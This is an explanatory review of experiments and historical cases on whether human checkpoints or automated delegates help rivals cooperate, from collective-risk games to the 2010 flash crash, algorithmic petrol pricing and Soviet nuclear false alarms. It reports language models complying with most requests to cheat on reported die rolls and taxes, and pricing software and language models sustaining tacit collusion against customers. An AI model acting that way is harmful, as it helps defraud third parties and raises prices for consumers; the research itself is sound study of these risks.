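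The mixed groups did no better than the groups of people, even though their programs came from successful groups. In the five mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the programs, but the programs had contributed slightly more. Most people who had used a program said they would rather play for themselves next time.

### When programs missed the target

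Much of the same team then ran a larger experiment, and this time groups did better when people played for themselves. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into 115 groups of four. In 71 groups everyone configured a program to play for them, and in the other 44 everyone chose their own moves. Groups that missed the target of 80 units had a 50% chance of losing everything. In some groups each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while in others they could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

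With five options, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in the first game, compared with about half of those that used programs (p = 0.001). With three options, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly. Over both versions, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that used programs.

The programs paid something in more rounds than people did, and with three options they paid more in total, an average of 92 units towards a target of 80. So they didn't fail because people had made them selfish. Many groups missed the target because the totals varied widely. If a group has 70 units before the last round, four people who notice the shortfall can each pay 3 and finish with 82, but four programs whose rules set a payment of 2 will finish with 78. The configuration table let a program respond to the others'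 last payments and to the size of the pool, but it had no setting for the round number. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the limits of these programs, not of delegation in general.

After the first game, the groups learned that they would play again, and people with programs could reconfigure them. People with programs whose group had failed raised their payments. Among groups playing without programs, those that had failed tended to pay less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues take this as a sign that delegation helps people focus on the goal instead of punishing each other. They may be right, but only seven groups without programs had failed the first game, so the comparison rests on little data. Some of the rise among people with programs could also be regression to the mean, since unusually low totals tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

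The 50% risk also makes the results harder to interpret. A player who pays a fair share keeps 20, and a player in a group that pays nothing also keeps 20 on average, so a group that ignores the target may prefer the gamble. A group that pays in 78 has clearly made a mistake, because its members have given up nearly half their money and still face the risk. The two experiments also differed in group size, setting and the detail of the programs, any of which might explain why their results conflict.

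### Deciding in advance

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) report that people cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles to act for them than when they drove themselves. They attribute this to selfish short-term rewards being less salient when people write instructions in advance. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, and the researchers had expected the opposite result (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without vehicles.

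The benefit of delegating to a machine may come from deciding in advance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that a related study led by de Melo found people were fairer when they acted through a program, and just as fair when they only stated in advance what they would do in each situation. If deciding early produces the benefit, a group could get it by asking people to do so, without automating anything.

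But people can also use a machine to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them. The table shows how many chose to be fully honest. The figures were almost the same whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

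| Who reported the rolls | What the person specified | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each number reported | 95% |
| A machine with rules | What to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Which of three sets of past reports to learn from | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

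The last figure partly reflects how the researchers counted, since only one of the dial's seven settings qualified as honest. But the pattern was the same when they measured the size of the false reports instead. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine, whereas writing a rule to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 makes the cheating hard to deny.

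This may explain why delegation looks different in the two kinds of experiment. In the collective-risk games, people chose or wrote rules about how much to pay. A company that tells an AI system to maximise its market share is more like the person turning the dial in the honesty experiments. A human decision made in advance is therefore more likely to restrain a competitor if it states what the machine may and may not do. Even explicit rules may not be enough, because people who wrote them were still less honest than people who reported for themselves.

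Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people and four language models, all since replaced by newer ones, would carry out written requests for full cheating. People complied with about 25% to 40% of these requests, although they earned more if they did. The models complied with about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Their compliance fell most when the user's instructions ended with a blunt prohibition that named the particular task.

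That is some of the best evidence that a person asked to carry out an order will sometimes refuse when a machine would not. But it concerns dishonesty rather than rivalry. The cheating took money from the researchers or, in a second task about tax, from a charity, and nobody fell behind a competitor by staying honest.

### Groups that include language models

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, come closest to comparing human approval with automatic action in a group. They asked 243 people to play bargaining games in groups of three. The players held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and took turns to propose trades that the others could accept or decline. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

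- An "Advisor" recommended a move, and the player could accept, change or ignore it.
- A "Coach" commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A "Delegate" made the move itself.

Players could also decline the help on any turn. They preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), but their group's total gains rose significantly only with access to the Delegate. The model's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games. With the Advisor and the Coach, however, people altered or rejected many of them and traded much as they would have without help. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". The Delegate's proposals also raised the gains of players who weren't using it by 21.6%.

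This result counts against the idea that a human veto is generally good for groups. It also shows that people don't always approve a machine's proposals, although the analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly did. But the game rewards people for making more and better trades, and no trade can cause a disaster, so caution is mostly a disadvantage. The same reluctance might be what a group needs in a race where one reckless move could harm everyone, but this game doesn't test that.

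Mixed groups have a further problem because people treat a player differently if they think it is a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three. People made every decision, but some were labelled as AI to the other players. Players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Rivals may therefore treat an automated competitor little better when a human has set its policy.

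How much people cooperate with a machine can depend on how it behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* describes a two-player experiment in which people cooperated with a fair language model about as much as with another person, but less with a selfish model or one that always cooperated. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, when people could secretly let a model decide for them, they did so about 41% of the time, and payoffs stayed much the same.

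Language models can also play without anyone choosing their strategy. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the original six-player game, with the chance of disaster set at eleven levels from 0% to 100%. When all the players in a group were copies of one model, the share of games in which they reached the target ranged from 2% (Qwen3-235B) to 100% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20).

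Four of the five models paid about the same at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk and paying was a waste, so their high success rates don't show that they understood the danger. In an earlier experiment with people, by contrast, half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Grok's groups kept paying long after they had reached the target and ended up with very little. Qwen's usually paid 2 per player for nine rounds and almost nothing in the tenth, so they missed a target that one more ordinary round would have reached. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

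Models also behave differently from people over a long game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people's contributions to a common fund usually decline from round to round, but only one of eleven models showed this decline, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Some models may therefore sustain cooperation better than people. But a group that relies on this has to know which models its members are using. Instructions matter too. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own cash mattered, Qwen paid an average of 10 units at a 90% risk, half the fair share.

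### Setting the policy or approving each move

People who pick or configure a program are out of the loop once the game starts, but the game can't start without their decision, so that decision is a human checkpoint at the beginning. The results in which 13 of 15 and 7 of 8 groups succeeded are therefore not examples of machines cooperating without people. If those results are more than luck, they suggest that groups cooperate more when people set the policy than when they decide each move, as do de Melo and colleagues' findings.

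For two companies in a race, this would mean deciding in January which tests a product must pass before launch, rather than leaving the decision to a manager in June, who has more reason to think about the next few weeks because the rival has just announced its own launch. The disadvantage, as Terrucha and colleagues found, is that a policy set in advance leaves no way to correct a mistake its writers didn't foresee. Their second game suggests a compromise in which the policy stays fixed for a period and people can revise it at set times, which would keep some of the commitment and still allow correction.

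Deciding early doesn't by itself resolve a prisoner's dilemma, however. In the game with two firms, where each gets 3 if both keep their checkpoints and 1 if both remove them, a firm that decides privately in January gains as much by removing its checkpoint as one that decides in June. But if firm A publicly commits to do whatever firm B does, B gets 3 by keeping its checkpoint and 1 by removing it. B then has a reason to keep its checkpoint, provided that B can see A's policy and believes A will follow it.

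## Do pauses and human decisions change outcomes in automated markets?

Laboratory games are short and played for a few pounds. In financial markets, rival firms' programs have traded with one another for years, and exchanges record every price. A human checkpoint often combines delay, human judgement and rules that bind every competitor, and these records help to separate their effects.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

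On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of offers to buy E-Minis had dropped 55% since the morning.

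1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, partly by hand. This time it took 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them on. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.
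3. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

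During those five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause brought back buyers and so led to the recovery. CME has an interest in making that claim, but the timing is consistent with it.

Trading restarted after the five-second pause without anyone having to approve it, and five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a price is falling. If the pause stopped the crash, it did so through delay and not human judgement.

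Prices rose after the pause because there were now enough buyers, even though the fund's program was selling about two and a half times as fast as before. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51.

One recovery after a pause isn't proof that the pause caused it, because the exchange's software stops trading only when prices are moving sharply, and some of those movements would reverse anyway.

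### When each firm paused on its own

Many firms that trade individual shares had their own pauses. Their systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. These pauses were human checkpoints in the strict sense, and they seem to have made the crash in individual shares worse.

According to the regulators' staff, people at these firms asked whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many decided to stop trading. Others switched to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

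These decisions were reasonable for each firm, but these firms normally stood ready to buy, and the exchanges stayed open without them. For some orders to sell at whatever price was available, the only offers to buy were token ones that nobody had expected to be used. Shares in a few well-known companies sold for a penny, and some buyers paid $100,000 for a share.

Suppose ten firms normally each offer to buy 100 shares at about $40, and investors want to sell 500. If nine firms pause, the tenth buys 100 and the remaining 400 sell for a penny each. If the exchange halts all trading instead, the sellers and buyers both wait, and nobody sells at a penny.

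The futures pause applied to every trader in the E-Mini and ended automatically. Each firm's pause applied only to that firm, and people decided when to end it. Because the pauses differed in both ways, the crash alone can't show which difference mattered more. The example suggests that the number of traders covered mattered more, since nine programs that stopped for a fixed ten minutes would have left the same gap.

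Refusing to act is also less safe in a market than in the exchange between two states, where a refusal ended the escalation. If a firm refuses to buy, sellers have nobody to trade with. A human checkpoint can therefore do harm when it stops a process that others depend on.

Human judgement did help later. By about 3 p.m., firms had checked their data and systems, buyers had returned and most prices were back to normal. That evening, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They had time to be careful because trades, unlike missile launches, can be cancelled afterwards.

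### Trading halts and the rush to sell

A trading halt, or "circuit breaker", is a rule that stops trading for a set time after a large price movement. After the flash crash, US exchanges first tried halts for individual shares. If the price of an S&P 500 company moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares after a large movement in an index. A halt gives people time to make decisions, but it isn't a human checkpoint if trading resumes automatically.

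Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, called for such ["deep breath mechanisms"] in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. But traders can see a halt coming and may act before it starts.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a trading halt. Anyone who still holds shares when a halt begins can't sell them until it ends, whatever the news, so some investors will want to sell beforehand. Their sales push the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives others more reason to sell. In the model, prices swing more and trading surges as the price nears that level, making a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues call this the "magnet effect" and report that market data support the model's predictions.

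The rush to sell can be a coordination failure. Investors who would all be content to wait may sell if they expect others to sell first, as a hunter abandons the stag if the other hunter seems likely to leave.

According to an earlier summary of Chen and colleagues' paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is irrational speculation and how much is useful risk sharing.

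The best-known warning about trading pauses comes from China in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed for the day.

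The pull may also affect buyers. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few shares that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within about 3% of a market-wide halt. Because the shares were few and unusual, this evidence is weaker than the sixfold increase might suggest.

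In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute halts in US share trading on four days. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen questioned whether such frequent pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". In the flash crash, buyers had disappeared for a few minutes although little about the companies had changed. In 2020, investors had good reason to think that many companies were worth less, and a 15-minute pause couldn't change that. The pauses may still have prevented some panic, but we can't tell from price movements alone what would have happened without them.

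Other checkpoints could cause the same rush. If companies know that a regulator will start to review new AI models in January, some may hurry to release theirs in December. A less predictable trigger might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of a set price would reduce the magnet effect.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to exchanges. Its staff could see that something was wrong, but they took about 45 minutes to stop the program. The firm lost more than $460 million.

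The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.) In the preceding days, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code the firm had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, customer orders set off the old code, which no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 small orders into four million trades in the shares of 154 companies. For 37 of those companies, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the share price moved by over 10%.

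Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Staff didn't normally read messages of that kind, and nobody acted on them.
- Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when trading began. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms. Somebody had to know the limit and notice that the firm had passed it.
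- While orders continued to go out, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then started running on those servers too.

Knight's staff were on the loop, because the program kept trading until they managed to stop it. More people watching the screen might have noticed the problem sooner, but it would still have grown while they worked out the cause. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders and let the staff investigate afterwards.

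A human checkpoint could also have prevented the accident if it had come earlier. The SEC thought that a simple rule requiring a second technician to check the installation could have caught the server that had been missed. A ten-minute delay for that check would have done little harm before trading began, whereas a person would have been far too slow to approve each of four million trades.

The SEC had already adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have automatic controls on their orders and their chief executive to certify them every year. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, also recommends automatic checks on all orders before they reach an exchange. Applying a rule to every broker reduces the disadvantage of being slowed by checks, because a firm that obeys it doesn't fall behind rivals that also obey.

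But Knight hadn't followed the rule. In March 2012 its chief executive had signed a certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it didn't say the firm's controls actually complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. These signatures show that people can sign off at a human checkpoint without making the decision it is meant to record.

Knight's failure is evidence about catching errors in one system. The firm wasn't responding to a rival's trades, and a quicker shutdown would have protected it and its trading partners without changing how other brokers competed.

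### Where cooperation harms customers

Cooperation between rivals would help in the races described so far, but when shops set prices, customers are better off if the shops don't cooperate. Two petrol stations both earn more if they keep prices high, but either can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which drivers benefit when the stations defect. Economists call it "tacit collusion" when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

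Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

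In a 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by 9% on average if the station had competitors, but not if it had none. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. An increase of that size would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10 cents.

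This is some of the best evidence from real markets that automation can change a collective outcome. The increase appeared only when two programs responded to each other. If the software merely helped a station predict demand, a station using it alone should also have gained. The study doesn't show whether a person approving each price would have prevented the increase, because it compares stations with and without the software.

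### People and pricing programs in the laboratory

Experiments can vary whether people or programs set prices. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, put participants into markets of three firms, each of which chose a high or a low price every round. In some markets, a program chose the price for one firm. It chose the high price in the first round. After that, its probability of choosing the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had chosen the high price in the previous round.

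Prices were significantly higher in markets with the program, even when participants didn't know whether one was present. But the firm that used it earned less than its rivals. When one rival cut its price and the other didn't, the program still set the high price half the time, and a firm with a high price sold nothing if anyone charged less. Keeping prices high helped all the firms but put the program's owner at a disadvantage, as might happen to a company that kept a safety check its rivals had dropped. In *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of the study, the program made no significant difference in four-firm markets.

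Participants in that experiment couldn't overrule the program. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants do so in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, which makes their experiment the closest test of a human checkpoint on prices. In it, 300 people played in pairs. Each player ran a firm and chose a whole-number price, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if it charged no more than 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 and the other charged 4, the cheaper firm earned 180 and its rival earned nothing.

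One group set its own prices. Members of a second group could let a program make all their decisions for a whole game of many rounds. Members of a third could get a recommended price from the program, which they could then change. The program had learned in simulations to charge 4. If the other firm undercut it, the program charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4.

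Even players who had handed over their decisions had to click through every round, so the groups spent similar amounts of time on each game. The experiment therefore largely separates the effect of human judgement from the effect of delay. The market price is the lower of the two firms' prices, and the table shows its average.

| Who set the prices | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| People, without a program | 2.52 | 3.12 |
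| People who could hand over the whole game | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| People who could get recommendations and change them | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both players in a pair let the program play for them, the price was always 4. When the program only recommended prices, the average was about 2.5 even in pairs where both players used it. Those pairs earned profits of 69 per round instead of 120, so human approval of each price removed most of the gain from collusion.

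People changed the recommendations often enough to break the pattern. They followed a recommendation to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. If two people each follow it 70% of the time and decide independently, both do so in only 49% of rounds (0.7²). After one firm undercut the other, the program recommended that both charge 1, and it didn't recommend 4 again until both had done so. People frequently charged more than 1, which prolonged the period of low prices.

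When a result needs everyone's approval, human refusal makes it less likely, as in the exchange between two states. That is good if the result is a war or a high price, but bad if it is an agreement to be careful.

Players who kept control while their rival handed the game to the program didn't show much restraint either. In about a third of such pairs, the person repeatedly undercut the program and then charged 1 to make it cooperate again. In theory, a player who does this consistently averages 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4 throughout, and leaves the rival with only 15. In the experiment, rivals earned about 21 per round against this strategy and about 90 otherwise. Normann and colleagues think these players wanted to beat the other person, since they had practised against the program and knew how it worked. If they are right, a person at a key node may make a race worse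 because they want to win, even when they would earn more by cooperating. This would count as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

However, people who played without any program learned to cooperate and had the highest prices by the fifth game. So the experiment shows that a mixture of people and programs can cooperate less than either does alone, not that people are generally worse at cooperating than machines.

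Whether people choose the program also seems to matter. Werner (2025) assigned the same kind of program to firms instead of letting participants decide. In his two-firm markets, prices tended to rise with the number of programs, as they did in the German duopolies.

Simulations suggest that language models can also learn to keep prices high. Normann and colleagues cite "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) as an example, but point out that most such research assumes firms will simply adopt the software. A manager who can overrule a language model may not protect customers as well as the participants in this experiment did, because their program recommended a number without giving reasons, while a language model can generate persuasive arguments for its price, like the agent's in Anthropic's trial with analysts.

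## Have human decisions stopped military escalation?

In the pricing experiment, people who could overrule a program lost most of what two firms could have gained by cooperating. Human checkpoints should do better in a military crisis, where a refusal can end the exchange. People who argue this usually cite Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers whose admirers say they saved the world.

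### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of the submarines, B-59. Its batteries were exhausted, and that night it surfaced to recharge them.

The National Security Archive (2022), an independent archive of declassified documents, has reconstructed what probably happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, went up to the conning tower with Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights at them and fired past the boat. Savitsky thought war had begun, so he called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get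 below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations and slipped away the next day.

Much of this comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and wasn't aboard B-59. In his only known public account, a talk in 1997, Arkhipov mentioned neither an order to prepare the torpedo nor any part he played in stopping one. In remarks quoted by the National Security Archive, he said that the shocked captain "physically could not give any orders". According to Peace News, three other officers agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while B-59 was still submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. The accounts differ even on whether the danger came before or after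 the submarine surfaced.

They also differ on whether Arkhipov could have refused. Peace News says that Savitsky, the captain, needed the consent of the two other senior officers on board to fire. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* describes a similar rule as part of the usual story, but warns that the details are controversial. The National Security Archive writes that in war the captain was certainly authorised to use his weapons. Arkhipov was a human checkpoint only if the consent rule existed, because without it he was a colleague who persuaded the captain, and Savitsky could have ignored him.

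The danger also began with a human decision, and Arkhipov had time to intervene partly because a blocked stairway caused a delay. He caught an error because he saw that the Americans weren't attacking. But the crew then told the Americans to back off, which may have changed what both sides did next.

### Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, judged the alarm false. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, repeat the popular version, in which he decided not to report the warning to his superiors, who might otherwise have ordered immediate nuclear retaliation.

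Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), disputes most of this. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov couldn't have kept this one to himself. He called the next command centre and insisted that the alarm was false. At least three more levels stood between him and any decision to act: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff.

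Podvig is certain that somebody at one of these levels would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, he argues, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to make the forces ready to retaliate. Soviet plans were to absorb an attack and strike back with whatever survived, so no missile would have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

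He still thinks Petrov deserves praise. The satellites' designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, and it took courage to contradict the machine. Petrov didn't know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and that is still unknown.

If Podvig is right, Petrov wasn't strictly a checkpoint, because the alarm went past him without his approval. He could only give his opinion to the superiors who had the authority to decide. His case is evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but it isn't evidence that a person can restrain a rivalry. The policy of waiting for explosions probably did more to prevent a war than any one officer could have.

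### The cases we hear about

A collection of stories about people who prevented a nuclear war can't show how often people prevent one, because it leaves out the occasions when they made matters worse and the uneventful ones. Podvig notes that false alarms "happened all the time", and most of the people who dismissed them are unknown. Secrecy also affects the record, since the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years.

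People have created nuclear dangers as well as ended them. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, and the two countries fought the Kargil War. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it selective data that mostly confirmed their fears, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the Soviet decision to raise nuclear readiness during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983.

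Suppose that software acting alone would launch an attack in 10 out of 1,000 tense situations. People in charge stop nine of those attacks but order attacks in five situations where the software would not have attacked, so the total falls from ten to six. If they order nine extra attacks instead of five, the total is still ten and the checkpoint has not reduced the number of attacks. People refuse nine attacks in both cases, so counting refusals alone can't show whether a checkpoint reduces attacks.

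Choosing cases more carefully only partly helps. Chatham House, a British policy institute, compared Able Archer and the 1983 false alarm with a 1995 Norwegian rocket launch that also alarmed Russia, to see how much the general level of tension matters. Such a comparison can show how people misread a signal or correct a mistake, but it can't show how much difference they made, because all three incidents ended without a war.

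### Why a slow decision can be dangerous

The main argument for human delay is that it allows time for doubt and diplomacy, and the events on B-59 fit this well. The main argument against it is that a side with slow decision-makers may fear losing them before they can respond. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear of a surprise attack can give two countries a reason to start a war that neither wants.

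In a stag hunt between two rival states, a slow human checkpoint on one side can make the other readier to defect by striking first. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, 100 units if it is struck first, and only 60 if it strikes first, because its attack might kill the rival's leaders before they can order full retaliation. If the state thinks the rival will strike with probability *q*, it loses 100*q* on average by waiting, so it does better to wait as long as *q* is below 60%. If the rival takes longer to decide, a surprise attack would prevent more of the retaliation, and the attacker would lose only 30. The state then does better to strike once *q* is above 30%.

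The slower side can remove this danger by making sure that it will retaliate even if its leaders are dead. If striking first also costs the attacker 100, it gains nothing by doing so, however frightened it is. The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter worked in four steps:

1. Somebody turned it on.
2. It watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors.
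3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leaders.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore kept a human checkpoint but moved it from the leaders to an official who would have had to decide without them. It might also have made the leaders more willing to wait for confirmation of a doubtful warning, because waiting would no longer risk losing the ability to retaliate.

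The person in the bunker, or the machine that gives him his authority, could make a mistake. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report by CSIS, an American think tank, adds that an attack on a rival's communications might accidentally trigger such a system. Delegating launch authority to other people carries similar risks, since a rogue officer could launch more easily. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan nevertheless delegated it in some circumstances.

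Since then, missiles have become faster and harder to detect, and a few writers want to go further than Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Most arguments for AI in this field are more modest. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that early warning already relies heavily on automation, as do some ways of retargeting missiles and sending launch codes to silos. More accurate warnings would mean fewer false alarms, and earlier warnings would give leaders more time. Automating one part of the loop could then make the human checkpoint in another part more useful.

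Those who oppose automation reply that there has been too little nuclear war to provide training data for such systems, and that rivals could hack them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams of human players knew of a weakness in the computers that controlled the other side's nuclear weapons. The weakness gave these teams an opportunity to attack, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of them chose to launch a nuclear attack.

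### Threats that nobody can call off

Governments may also want to remove a human checkpoint because it weakens their threats, even if it doesn't slow them down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than crash. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other then has to swerve or crash. If both do this, they crash. Schelling thought that nuclear crises work in much the same way. A leader who can still refuse to launch, like a driver who can still steer, makes a less convincing threat.

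Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more convincing. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike on the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half of the participants imagined that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half imagined that a computer would.

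Participants thought a nuclear strike was about 12 percentage points more likely if the computer was in charge than if Putin would decide. They were also more willing to give in to the computer's threat, as 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11% for Putin's. But they put the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher with the computer. A second experiment with about 1,060 people used less emphatic wording and produced similar results, except that the difference in willingness to give in was no longer statistically significant.

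The researchers then tested both versions on 117 British members of parliament. The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat (39%), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down.

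This research varies whether a person or a machine makes the final decision, but it measures only what the threatened side believes and wants. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is on, which a government might struggle to prove in a real crisis. Still, the results suggest that a leader could gain something by giving up control. In this case, a binding commitment gives a leader a reason to remove a checkpoint, whereas in the earlier example a company's binding public promise to match its rival's checkpoint helped keep both in place.

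### Wargames with officers and officials

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exploratory wargame about a conventional conflict involving both people and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The outcome on B-59 depended on understanding a signal.

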